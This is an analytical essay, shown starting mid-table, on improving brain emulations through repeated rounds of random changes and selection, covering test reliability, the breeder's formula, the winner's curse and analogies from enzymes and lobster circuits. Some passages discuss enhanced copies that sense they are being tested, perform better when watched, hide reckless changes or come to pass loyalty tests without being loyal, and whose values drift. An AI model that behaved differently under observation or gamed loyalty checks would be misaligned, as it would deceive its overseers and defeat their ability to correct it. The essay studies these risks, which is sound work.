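| General ability test (this century's data) | 0.22 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

Choosing at random would get 50%. Results also vary a lot between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, the correlation for structured interviews is below 0.18. Combining tests helps. Sackett and colleagues calculated an average correlation of 0.47 across the possible combinations of five common predictors. They also found that tests built around the job tend to do better than tests of general traits, so experimenters who want engineers should probably test copies on engineering tasks.

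*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping ability tests in hiring and admissions despite the lower figures. Most of the studies also judge performance by supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor may overlook much of what an employee knows.

People searching for better minds would most want to improve research ability, but the evidence there is thinner. American universities have long used the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test lasting a few hours, to choose doctoral students. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that GRE scores did not predict which students at Vanderbilt University would finish the doctorate, publish more first-author papers or win a grant. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objects that the programme was highly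 selective. Its students could all reason well already, so the results show only that other qualities account for the differences among them.

Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, partly answered the objection. They studied students whom a Vanderbilt programme had admitted without considering their GRE scores, which ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile, and again found no association. But *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences* puts the number of students at 28, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three. The same paper cites earlier work by Kuncel and colleagues, on 1,753 people, in which GRE scores and undergraduate grades helped predict publications. The outcome is also hard to measure. *Predictors of Student Productivity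 in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* counts first-author papers but notes that one influential paper may represent more work than three small ones.

The objection about selective programmes matters a good deal for emulations, because variants of one able engineer may differ less than applicants for a job do. If their abilities are only u times as spread out, the usual formula turns a correlation of r into

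ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

A correlation of 0.31 falls to 0.16 if the spread is halved and rises to 0.55 if it is doubled. A batch that includes many badly damaged variants has a wide spread, so a short test should be good at finding the damaged ones. It will be much worse at ranking the few that remain after those are removed.

These numbers may not hold for copies. The correlation could be lower among variants, because people who do well on ability tests also tend to differ from others in schooling and health, and changing a receptor won't produce those differences. It could also be higher, because much of the variation in people's job performance comes from their training, managers and home circumstances, all of which a test on copies can hold constant. The experimenters could measure the correlation by giving a few hundred variants both an hour of puzzles and a year of engineering work. They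 would have to repeat the measurement from time to time, since a search that keeps selecting on the puzzles will tend to find changes that help with puzzles in particular.

Alex Mennen, who defended evolutionary search, concluded that it will be slow in subjective time, however fast it looks from outside, unless somebody finds a much quicker way to evaluate a brain than letting it attempt difficult tasks. Fifty rounds of one-year tests take fifty subjective years. That is about ten weeks of calendar time on hardware running 260 times faster than a human brain, which is Hanson's figure for small uploads.

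Mennen counted the slowness of the search as a safety advantage, because emulations living at the same speed would have decades to watch what it was producing. Biological regulators would not have this advantage, because they would have only ten weeks.

### What a score can miss

People usually do better on a test the second time they take it. This hardly matters within a round, because variants and baseline copies start with the same amount of practice. But if the experimenters build the next round from the winning copy as it was at the end of the test, its successors will remember the test, and scores will rise from round to round even if nothing else improves. The experimenters can avoid this by making the winning change again in the original saved state, which has no memory of the test. The new copy will then lack whatever else the winner learned during its year of engineering, which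 the experimenters may want to keep.

A real gain can also be narrow. An American student practised repeating strings of digits for about 230 hours and raised his span from 7 digits to nearly 80, but he could still recall only about six letters because the tricks he had learned were for digits. A change to the brain could be just as specific, even if nobody intended it. For example, cells that hold a signal for longer might help a copy remember a list but also make it slower to drop a bad idea. The best protection is to test abilities the experimenters weren't trying to improve, such as reading a colleague's mood or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. But each extra test adds to the cost, and nobody can list everything a good engineer does.

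Damage may take a long time to appear. Some drugs for psychosis cause involuntary movements that begin only after months or years of treatment. An emulation whose synapses change faster than normal might learn very well for a month, then begin to lose older memories as new ones overwrite them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 22*, a reading-group post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that the brain is robust only against troubles that animals meet, such as ageing and internal bleeding. It would not have evolved protection against someone adjusting one number in every synapse at once. If that is right, people's recoveries from injury are a poor guide to how a variant will function in its tenth year.

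*The Biointelligence Explosion* points out that randomised trials of radical genetic enhancement would take decades because humans live so long. Emulations running at 260 times human speed would finish a twenty-year trial in four weeks, but somebody would still have to live through all twenty years. Running twenty copies for one year each would be no substitute, because none of them would reach the second year.

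A changed copy may also work out that it is being tested. People try harder when someone is watching, and a copy has a strong reason to do so if it expects the experimenters to stop running it after a bad score. The test then measures what the copy can do under pressure, which may be well above its usual performance. A copy could also hide changes in its character, for example that it has become reckless or has stopped caring about its colleagues.

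Shulman proposed using exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the running software to find out whether emulations were loyal. Staged situations are far more powerful with emulations than with people because experimenters can restart a copy from the same saved state. They could offer a copy the chance to falsify a safety report, restart it, and offer the chance again with some small sign that nobody is watching. After several hundred repetitions with different signs, they would know whether the copy's honesty depends on believing it is being watched. The method fails with a copy that always assumes it is being watched. Observing the software should help in principle, but experimenters who don't understand how the emulated brain works can see every cell fire without knowing which pattern corresponds to a lie.

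Shulman was considering unaltered emulations. All copies of one saved state begin with the same motives, so one thorough examination covers every copy, at least until experience changes them. A search for better emulations produces new, unexamined brains in each round, so the examination has to be repeated every time.

### How selection could change what an emulation wants

Mennen thought it would be very difficult to select emulations for intelligence without considerable value drift. He put the argument briefly, and it needs several premises:

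1. The experimenters choose variants by score, and the score measures work, not motives.
2. In a brain, the machinery of motivation and the machinery of thought are entangled, so many changes that affect one also affect the other.
3. Nobody understands the brain well enough to tell which changes leave motives alone, or to read the motives off afterwards.
4. Each round builds on the last, so changes in motives that nobody notices accumulate.

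If all four hold, the search will produce more capable emulations that want different things from the person they were copied from, and the experimenters may not find out until the emulations act on those wants.

There is good medical evidence for the entanglement. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs prescribed only to help them move. The drugs imitate dopamine, a signalling chemical involved in both movement and reward. *Shulman On Superorgs* supports the premise on more general grounds. Hanson thought it far from obvious that a large mind's values can be easily separated from the rest of it. He suspected that Shulman pictured them as something like a small file, easy to store and to copy into every part of a large system. But when parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with everything else,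 and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

Although selection acts only on test scores, it can favour some motives because they affect the score. An engineer who would rather design pumps than have dinner with friends will probably design more pumps. Selection of this kind can move an emulation's values further than random changes would. Suppose each round shifts the values by one small step of fixed size. After 100 rounds, steps in random directions would partly cancel and typically leave the values about 10 steps from where they began, while steps in the same direction would leave them 100 steps away. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes what such selection might lead to, a world of conscious workers whose lives are ceaseless drudgery because humour, love, games and art no longer help anyone compete. The paper does not predict this, and holds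 that we have no strong reason to think that competition will reward such lives or that it won't.

Experimenters could also score variants on their motives, using Shulman's loyalty tests, and reject any that fail. This would catch large changes, but selection would then also favour variants that are good at passing the tests, whether or not they are loyal. Genes and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so Hanson thought that pushing loyalty further would reduce other abilities, perhaps mental agility.

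A saved state of the original engineer offers another check. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people could preserve whole minds as emulations and ask them what they think of later choices. Experimenters could restart the original engineer after each round, explain what the new variant decided and why, and ask whether the engineer would have wanted that. Unlike a written list of values, the original can respond to cases nobody foresaw. The check would work best in the early rounds, because later the original may be unable to follow the variant's reasons and might reject a wise decision or approve a bad one that sounds plausible. The check also covers only the decisions that experimenters think to show the original.

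People disagree about how much a little drift matters. Mennen distinguished between changing which things a mind cares about and changing how much weight it gives to each. If an aim disappears, a more powerful mind will neglect it more thoroughly, so the harm grows with ability. A change of weights may matter less as ability grows, because a very capable mind might satisfy nearly all its aims at once. A critic replied that this makes no sense for empathy and sadism, where satisfying one defeats the other. Mennen answered that most pairs of aims are not directly opposed. That is probably true, but one opposed pair is enough to support the critic's objection, and humans do have a capacity for cruelty. Mennen himself thought that this capacity made outcomes worse than extinction slightly more likely if the search began with a human mind than if someone built an artificial one from scratch.

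In an essay reproduced in *Superintelligence 22*, Hanson argued that people should want to share a mutually acceptable law with future robots, since those who can get what they want through trade have little need to share values. We choose a country to live in more for its safety and prosperity than for its citizens' answers to surveys about values. By the same reasoning, drift in an emulation's tastes would be tolerable as long as the emulation respected contracts and property. But respect for law is also partly a motive, and nothing in the search specifically protects it from drifting. To the extent that fear of punishment keeps people law-abiding, it may stop working on variants that have become much more capable than the police.

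### Slow rounds, early stopping and rivals

One way Mennen suggested to limit the drift in values is to leave a long time between rounds, so that the improved emulations can study the search and find ways to make later rounds disturb values less. They might eventually learn to improve themselves with almost no further drift, and Mennen thought this might happen before their values had drifted too far.

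This relies on emulations that have already drifted a little to judge how much drift is too much. They may do it well if their understanding grows faster than their values change, but nobody knows whether it will. Long rounds also leave more time for ordinary experience to change an emulation. Shulman's superorganisms would limit this change by ending each copy after a set time and starting a fresh one from the same saved state. The two ideas could be combined by having the improved emulations spend years studying the problem and write down what they learn, then starting the next round from a state saved before those years.

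The other remedy is to stop the search early, once it has produced emulations that are somewhat more intelligent than any human but still have values close to ours. They would then switch to a safer method. Mennen suggested that they might work out how to build an artificial intelligence with good values from scratch, if that turned out to be easier than continuing the search without much more drift in values. This remedy depends on a modest gain in intelligence being enough for such a task, and on the improved emulations wanting to stop, which they may not if the search has favoured ambition.

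Both remedies need coordination, as Mennen recognised, because a cautious group gains little if others carry on. Suppose each round raises output by 1%. After a subjective year, a laboratory that runs one round a year has raised its output by 1%, while a rival that runs one a month has raised its output by nearly 13%.

Shulman explained why even a small lead could be decisive. If anyone can copy a skilled emulation, employers will keep making copies until wages fall to the cost of running one. An emulation that produces 5% more on the same hardware can then pay up to 5% more for that hardware, which prices out rivals who live on their wages. A lineage that refuses an alteration because it might cause insanity or change its values could therefore disappear, even if it was right to refuse. Emulations with savings or their own hardware could hold out for longer. Bostrom distinguished dying out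 from shrinking as a share of the population and its wealth, and cautious emulations with property might only shrink.

A national ban would face the same difficulty between countries. Shulman thought an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks. If two countries' economies start at the same size, and one doubles every month while the more careful country's doubles every two months, the first will be 64 times as large as the second after a year. The careful country might drop its rules to keep up, or lose most of its influence.

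Mennen concluded that it would be safer for one owner to control emulation technology, or for governments to regulate it heavily, than for everyone to have it. He expected people who worry more about bad actors than about accidents to disagree. Bostrom concluded more broadly that if competition does reward the loss of what we value, the only lasting remedy is a single authority that can control the direction of evolution worldwide.

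Shulman sketched how rivals who did not trust one another might enforce an agreement. Each side would contribute copies of its trusted emulations to joint inspection teams, which could check that nobody was running forbidden experiments on emulations. The inspectors could send out only short, public messages and would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so that they could not take secrets back to their own side. Shulman noted that a police force made up entirely of copies of one reliable mind could enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny. The inspectors' values would therefore need at least as much testing as those of any variant.

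## Selecting the best and repeating

After scoring the variants, the experimenters copy the highest-scoring variant and change the copies to start the next round. If every round improved the emulation's output by 1%, a hundred rounds would nearly triple it. But the early rounds might find most of the helpful changes, leaving less to gain later. Breeders worked out long ago how to calculate the gain from a single round of selection, and forecasters disagree mainly about the gains from later rounds.

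### The gain from one round

Let m be the average effect of a change, compared with the baseline copy, and let σ be the standard deviation of the true effects across variants. Most changes do harm, so m is usually negative.

Suppose for now that tests are perfect. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the best of n variants will on average be σ × E(n) above m, where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. E(n) is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million.

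Real scores include luck, so they are more spread out than the true effects. If the reliability of the test is r, the standard deviation of the scores is σ/r, and the top score is on average σ × E(n)/r above the mean. Only part of that lead is real. A variant that scores one point above the mean is, on average, truly better than the mean by r² points. Multiplying the winner's lead by r² gives

expected gain = m + r × σ × E(n).

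This is the breeder's formula for the response to selection, with r² in place of heritability. Walsh (2016), in lecture notes on population genetics, notes that selection produces no response, however strong it is, if parents' traits don't predict their offspring's. In a search on emulations, the only part of the winner's score lost between rounds is the part due to luck.

Making more copies is a weak way to increase the gain. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the square root of 2 ln n as an upper bound on E(n), and doubling that bound requires raising n to the fourth power. Going from 10 variants to 100 adds 0.97 to E(n), going to 1,000 adds another 0.73, and going to 10,000 adds another 0.61. It would take ten billion variants to double the value of E(n) for 1,000.

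### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the average change costs an emulated engineer 2 points of performance, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of variants are then better than the baseline copy. Suppose also that the luck in a single test has a standard deviation of 3.46 points. The reliability of one test is

2/√(2² + 3.46²) = 0.5.

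With 1,000 variants tested once each, the expected gain is −2 + 0.5 × 2 × 3.24, or 1.2 points. Averaging four tests of each variant halves the effect of luck on its score, which raises the reliability to 0.76 and the expected gain to 2.9 points. Testing a million variants once each would give the same expected gain but require 250 times as many tests.

| Variants | Top score, one test each | True gain, one test each | True gain, four tests each |
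|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 13.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.5 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

Experimenters who can run 4,000 tests could also give ten tests to each of 400 variants, which would gain about 3.2 points. They would gain more, about 3.8 points, by testing 1,000 variants once each, discarding the worst 800 and giving the other 200 fifteen more tests each.

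Better guesses about what to change would also help a lot. If the average harm fell from 2 points to 1, the gain would rise by one point, slightly more than from testing ten times as many variants. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggests where to look for them. Researchers can study why billions of living people differ in ability. They can also find out what evolution increased on the way to human brains, and increase it further.

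### The winner's curse

In the example with 1,000 variants and one test each, the winner scores 11 points above the baseline copy but is actually only 1.2 points better, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability. This is called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

A larger batch makes the winner's curse worse, because more variants have a chance to score well by luck. With a million variants, the top score is 17.5 points, but the true gain is still only 2.9. In a batch of fewer than 28 variants, each tested once, the top scorer is on average worse than the copy the experimenters started from.

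To correct for this, experimenters can test the winner again, with new random numbers and new problems, and use only the new score. They can then compare the real gain with the apparent one. Plant breeders make a similar comparison when they divide the response they got by the strength of the selection they applied. The textbook chapter *Selection Response* calls this ratio realized heritability. In the example, the winner scores 13 points above the average variant but is really 3.2 points above it. The ratio is about a quarter, which is r², as expected. If the ratio in a real search were much lower, the test would be less reliable than the experimenters had thought, or the effects would not follow a normal distribution.

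The top scorer is also probably not the best variant in the batch. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a batch of 100 needs a reliability of about 0.91 to give even odds that the top scorer is the best. In a batch of a million, the top scorer will hardly ever be the best, even at a reliability of 0.95. The search can still improve, because it only needs a variant better than the last one, and the expected gain keeps rising with batch size even as the chance of finding the very best falls.

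### Twenty rounds

Suppose the experimenters run 20 rounds, each with 1,000 variants and four tests per variant. If every round gains as much as the first, the total gain is 58 points. Adding up the winning scores without retesting would give an estimate of about 130.

In the earlier example of design trials, engineers differed with a standard deviation of 20 points, so a gain of 58 points is nearly three standard deviations. If the search started from an engineer three standard deviations above average, who is better than all but one in 740, the final emulation would perform at a level that about one engineer in 550 million reaches, which is too rare for any employer to recruit.

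If the average harm and the spread both shrink by a tenth each round, while the reliability stays the same, each round gains a tenth less than the one before. Twenty rounds then gain about 25 points, and the total could never exceed 29, however many rounds were run. The final emulation would be about as good as the best engineer in 100,000. Such an emulation is still valuable, but a company might do as well by looking harder for someone to emulate.

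Keeping the reliability the same would also take more tests each round, because the true differences between variants shrink while the luck in a test does not. By the twentieth round, the experimenters would need about 220 tests of each variant. If they kept to four, the total gain would be only about 13 points. From the fourteenth round on, the top scorer would on average be worse than the copy it replaced, so the experimenters should stop.

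Fisher's geometric model predicts a shrinking gain. If performance falls with the square of the distance from the optimum, and the experimenters make smaller changes as they get closer, the average harm and the spread shrink together. The invented numbers fit an emulation that starts 29 points below its optimum and closes a tenth of the gap in each round. They also imply an effective dimension of about 58, which is optimistically low for a brain. If it were 10,000, changes with the same chance of helping would typically alter performance by about a hundredth of a point, and four tests wouldn't be enough to distinguish the variants.

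### Combining separate finds

Keeping only the best variant discards most of the improvements found in a round. In the example, about 160 of the 1,000 variants are better than the baseline copy. The ten with the highest scores are really about 2 points better on average. If their effects added up, a copy with all ten changes would gain 20 points in one round, as much as seven rounds of keeping only the best variant.

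In Fisher's model, combining helpful changes gains less than the sum of their separate gains, because the changes partly correct the same faults. Ten changes that each gain 2 points would together gain about 7.5, since they would overshoot in the direction they share. Reducing all ten to about 60% of their strength would raise the gain to about 12. Combining changes still does much better than keeping one, provided that someone tests the combination at several strengths.

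Experimenters can combine changes to an emulation's settings or connections because they have a record of each change and can apply them all to the same saved state. If Hanson was right about merging, they can't combine what different copies have learned, so the search's gains from training will mostly have to come from one lineage at a time.

If the landscape has many peaks, a single lineage might also climb a low one and stop there, even with thousands of useful changes left elsewhere. Running several lineages from different people gives some protection against this but slows each one down. Ten lineages with 100 variants each would gain 1.8 points per round rather than 2.9. When a lineage gets stuck, the experimenters can also use saved states to go back five rounds and follow the variant that came second.

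### Effects that aren't normal

The formula depends most heavily on the normal distribution at the extremes, where the winners come from. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares the best of 10,000 draws from two distributions. The best draw is 3.85 for a standard normal distribution and about 49.7 for a log-normal distribution whose logarithm is standard normal. The latter is some 22 standard deviations above the log-normal's mean. If the effects of changes were distributed like this, a bigger batch would be well worth testing, and one extraordinary variant might bring more improvement than twenty ordinary rounds.

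Log-normal results are common where success depends on many factors multiplied together. Suppose a design works only if ten steps all go right. A change that makes each step 5% more likely to succeed makes the whole design 63% more likely to work. This is a reason to expect a few variants to be far more productive than the rest, at least on long and difficult work.

The opposite case is at least as likely in a brain. Changes can do unlimited harm, while the most helpful ones may gain only a few points. Suppose a tenth of the variants in the example were ruined and each scored 50 points below the baseline copy. The standard deviation of the batch would rise from 2 points to about 14.5. Even with a perfect test, someone who put that number into the formula would predict a gain of 40 points. The real gain would be about 4.4, because the ruined copies widen the spread without adding any high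 scorers. Experimenters should therefore remove the obviously damaged variants before estimating σ.

### How far forecasters expect it to go

Hanson's wage forecast supposes about 1,000 useful tweaks, and he expects the gains to run out early. In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Peter McCluskey reported that Hanson accepted that tweaks could produce moderate enhancements fairly quickly, "at most doubling IQ", before returns diminish.

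Not every one of the thousand tweaks would be a step up in intelligence. One that Hanson discusses would suppress an emulation's sex drive, perhaps with a switch, so that it spends less time and attention on romance. This might make it a better employee, but repeating the tweak every round would bring no further gain.

Hanson expects limits partly because of an argument he makes about artificial intelligence, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson argues against a local intelligence explosion, in which one small team finds a powerful new design and its system soon outperforms the rest of the world. He compares brains to ecosystems, cities and economies, where the overall architecture matters less than a large amount of capable detail. He also thinks that many separate modules contribute to each mental task, which would explain why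 people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. If so, a single change to a brain would be unlikely to improve everything at once.

These reasons cast more doubt on a sudden leap than on a slow search, which improves many details one at a time. The passage is also very compressed. A reader complained to Muehlhauser that the works Hanson cites often don't support his assertions as strongly as he states them, and Muehlhauser agreed.

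McCluskey argued that Hanson's scenario would be partly wrong if tweaks to an emulated bonobo could produce something more intelligent than a human. He thought that only small changes to Hanson's assumptions about how tweakable brains are would make this possible. Hanson says that human and other primate brains seem to differ only modestly. If modest differences were enough to make humans more intelligent than apes, another set of modest differences might produce something as far beyond us.

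Hanson answers that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. A small difference in brains may have been enough to let culture accumulate, and culture then produced most of the human advantage. On this view, crossing that threshold again would gain nothing. This is a plausible account of human success, but it doesn't show that further changes to the brain would be useless. People who share a culture still differ greatly in ability, partly because their brains differ.

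Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* argues that tweaks could go much further than Hanson allows. Research on living brains is slow because opening someone's skull is dangerous and governments restrict experiments. Emulations would remove both obstacles, and people would find more useful tweaks as they learned more about brains. But the two examples the review develops are a permanent version of stimulant drugs and direct control of an emulation's reward centres. Both make a worker more single-minded, and neither is evidence that a search could keep raising intelligence.

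Mennen thought that emulations running an evolutionary search on themselves could probably set off an intelligence explosion, because the improved minds could improve the search. Another participant in the same online discussion expected tailor-made superintelligences in a weekend. On hardware running 260 times faster than a human brain, a weekend would give emulations less than a year and a half of subjective time, enough for only one round of year-long tests.

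According to Mennen, Hanson did not think that such enhancements would dramatically affect a society of emulations even if they worked. The two might agree about the first few rounds and still disagree about what follows, because Hanson sees a smarter emulation mainly as a better worker, while Mennen thinks it would also be better at finding further enhancements.

### Methods that can be extended

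In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that an intelligence explosion would require an extendible method of making minds, meaning one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent minds. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, since improving how people conceive doesn't make their children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't either, because once an emulation is accurate, making it more accurate won't make it think better. Chalmers thought machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because someone who has produced a mind by either method can improve the procedure and run it for longer.

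A search on emulations combines the two kinds of method. Emulation supplies a mind of human ability, and artificial evolution is meant to improve it. Chalmers thought people might make emulated brains more intelligent by modifying them, but that getting beyond the human level would take some method other than emulation. Even if artificial evolution is extendible when it builds a mind from nothing, it may not work when it has to start from a human brain. Chalmers noted the objection that we are at a local maximum, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. He didn't find this very plausible, but he had no proof against it.

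Even an extendible method leads to an explosion only if improvements lead to further improvements. This requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the eighth is more than twice as intelligent as the original. But Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail, with an increase of 10% leading to one of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its original level.

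If each round of the worked search gains a tenth less than the one before, the improved emulations must make the search about 11% more productive each round just to keep the gain steady. The first round improves the engineer by 2.9 points, about a seventh of the standard deviation among engineers. Replacing the people who run a search with others who are better by that much seems unlikely to raise its yield by 11%. Most of the improvement would have to come from elsewhere, such as the growing record of which changes had helped.

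The ability being selected for also has to be the one that improves the search. Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence", using one capacity that amplifies itself and a second that we care about and that rises with the first. In a search on emulations, the self-amplifying capacity would be skill at finding better emulations. A search that selects for pump design may produce excellent pump designers who are no better than anyone else at neuroscience. To get Mennen's explosion, the experimenters would probably have to select for skill at the search itself, and testing that skill might take years.

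### What doubling IQ could mean

An IQ shows where someone's test result falls among other people's. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. The scale has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. How much a doubling amounts to also depends on the starting point. An emulation that went from 70 to 140 would still be at a familiar human level, but one that went from 150 to 300 would be beyond what any test can measure.

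Psychologists once calculated a child's IQ by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100, so doubling an IQ had a clear meaning. An eight-year-old who performed like a typical sixteen-year-old had an IQ of 200. The method does not work for adults, because a typical eighty-year-old does not reason twice as well as a typical forty-year-old.

On the modern scale, an IQ of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the average. If the normal curve held that far out, about one person in 76 billion would reach it, or one or two of all the people who have ever lived. Nobody could calibrate a test at that level. In the worked search, a gain of 6.7 standard deviations would be 133 points. That would take 46 rounds if every round gained as much as the first. If each round's gain were a tenth smaller than the last, the total would never reach 133 points.

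Hanson may have meant something looser, such as an emulation that gets twice as much done in each subjective hour, which an employer could measure. Doubling output would be less impressive than an IQ of 200 in some trades and perhaps more impressive in others, because output doesn't rise evenly with test scores. Hanson believes that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work, while people who expect an explosion often assume that it is.

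Chalmers pointed out that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it doesn't. Minds that score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on one scale rise by equal steps on a logarithmic one. He therefore limited his argument to measures that roughly agree with our intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions come from comparing people with one another and with animals. For a mind beyond the human range, it would be more informative to forecast particular achievements, such as how long the mind would take to design a working pump or prove a given theorem.

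## What searches of opaque systems have achieved

Nobody can run a search on emulations yet, so forecasts of what one could do rest largely on guesses. But people have run similar searches on other systems they did not understand: a lobster's nerve circuit, enzymes, fish, rats and artificial neural networks. None of these closely resembles a human brain, but the searches provide figures for how often changes help, how long the gains continue and what gets worse in the process.

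### Twenty million versions of a stomach circuit

In crabs and lobsters, a small group of nerve cells drives the muscles of the pylorus, a part of the stomach that filters food. The cells fire in turn in a repeating three-part rhythm. Modellers often reduce the group to three cells and seven synapses, each letting one cell quieten another. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* uses such a model.

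In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), the neuroscientists Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how precisely an animal has to tune such a circuit. They simulated every combination of five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each synapse, a total of 20,250,000 circuits. In about a fifth of these, the cells fired in the right order. The researchers then compared the circuits with recordings from living lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of the cycle, and found that 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the animals' range on every measure.

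Two of these circuits could produce almost the same rhythm with very different synapses and different versions of the cells. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for simpler model circuits, which researchers evolved on a computer to produce the rhythm. Seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the values allowed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that many settings must lead to the same output because a circuit has many more parameters than its output has features. The same should be true of a brain whose effective dimension is far below its number of synapses, though producing a three-part rhythm is a much simpler task than engineering.

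Trying every combination of parameter values is possible only for very small circuits. In *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012) needed 10,485,760 simulations to vary eight parameters of a two-cell model of the circuit that times a leech's heartbeat. With five values for each parameter, 20 parameters would take 95 trillion simulations, and an emulation with 30 brain-wide settings would take nearly 10²¹.

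Prinz and colleagues were also looking for circuits that matched a living animal's, not better ones. Their result suggests that working alternatives are common, at least when the cells are suitable. They had picked cells from an earlier catalogue that behaved roughly like the real ones.

Circuits that look identical can still react differently to a disturbance. *Mapping circuit dynamics* gives the example of a pulse of current, which shifts the timing of a rhythm by an amount that depends on the hidden connections. Similarly, two variants of an emulated engineer might earn the same score in an ordinary month but behave quite differently after a bereavement or a week without sleep. To find such differences, experimenters have to test variants under unusual conditions too.

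### Enzymes

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Chemists still cannot reliably predict which sequence of amino acids will do a given job, according to *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution*. They often use directed evolution instead, for which Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They make random changes to an enzyme's gene, put the changed genes into bacteria, measure how well each resulting protein works and start the next round from the best. *Potential for Applying Continuous Directed Evolution to Plant Enzymes* calls this an "act first, ask questions later" approach because its results do not depend on prior knowledge of the enzyme.

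In each round, a team tests a set of hundreds to millions of variants, called a library. Even millions may cover only part of the possible variants. If just six positions in a protein can each hold any of the 20 standard amino acids, there are 64 million combinations, as *PROFICS* points out. But a team rarely needs the best one. Nov (2013), in *Fitness Loss and Library Size Determination in Saturation Mutagenesis*, simulated such searches and found that the usual rules for choosing a library's size are too cautious, so smaller libraries are often good enough. This would be expected from the breeder's formula, in which the best score rises slowly with the number of variants.

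Most random changes to an enzyme do nothing useful, and many ruin it. *Enhancing a de novo enzyme activity by computationally-focused ultra-low-throughput screening* describes a search through 522 variants of a newly designed enzyme, with an average of three to five mutations each. About 300 had lost most of their activity, probably because the protein no longer folded properly. If each variant had four mutations and each acted independently, roughly one mutation in five would have ruined the enzyme.

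The ten best variants in the first test seemed to be at least about twice as active as the original. When the team purified the ten proteins and tested them again, only one was a real improvement, and it was about twice as good, an example of the winner's curse. The team made more progress with a small number of variants that a computer had ranked by predicted stability, so a little theory about which changes leave a protein intact helped more than a larger random library.

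A successful round can produce large gains. *Promiscuity Guided Evolution of Decarboxylative Aldolases for Synthesis of Tertiary γ‐Hydroxy Amino Acids* describes a round in which chemists combined changes at five positions, leaving out those that were harmful on their own. They tested 704 variants, at most about a quarter of the possible combinations, and the enzyme's activity rose by up to 2.6 times. Ten rounds that each doubled an enzyme's activity would increase it about a thousandfold.

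Progress usually slows, however. In *Experimental Rugged Fitness Landscape in Protein Sequence Space*, researchers replaced part of a virus's coat protein with an arbitrary sequence and selected for the ability to infect bacteria. Progress stopped after the seventh generation, probably because the libraries of variants were too small, so the team gradually enlarged them from a hundred variants to a million. After 20 rounds, the virus was about 17,000 times as infectious as at the start. The team estimated that, on a logarithmic scale, about the first 40% of the climb was smooth and the rest was broken up by many local peaks. Climbing much higher by random changes would take enormous libraries. Engineers can sometimes cross from one peak to a better one by temporarily relaxing the selection or making several mutations at once.

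Enzyme engineers have a rule that you get what you screen for. A variant may do well in the test in a way that nobody wanted. To guard against this, the chemists who combined changes at five positions let the reaction run for eight hours instead of one, because a short test might have favoured enzymes that soon fell apart or went on to break down their own product. A search on emulations could similarly favour changes that produce a month of brilliant work ending in exhaustion.

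How much of this applies to brain emulations depends on where the search starts. The designed enzyme and the arbitrary viral protein both worked poorly at first, so they had much room to improve. A human brain is probably already on the rugged upper part of the fitness landscape for the work it evolved to do. For work that is new in human history, an emulation might have more room to improve, like an enzyme that a chemist has applied to an unfamiliar reaction.

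### Guppies and rats

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies, small tropical fish, directly for brains that were large or small relative to their bodies. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how the team set up three breeding stocks of 75 pairs each and produced one large-brained and one small-brained line from each. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let every pair breed first. They then weighed the parents' brains, adjusted for body length, and bred from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their length. They chose 30 pairs in each later generation.

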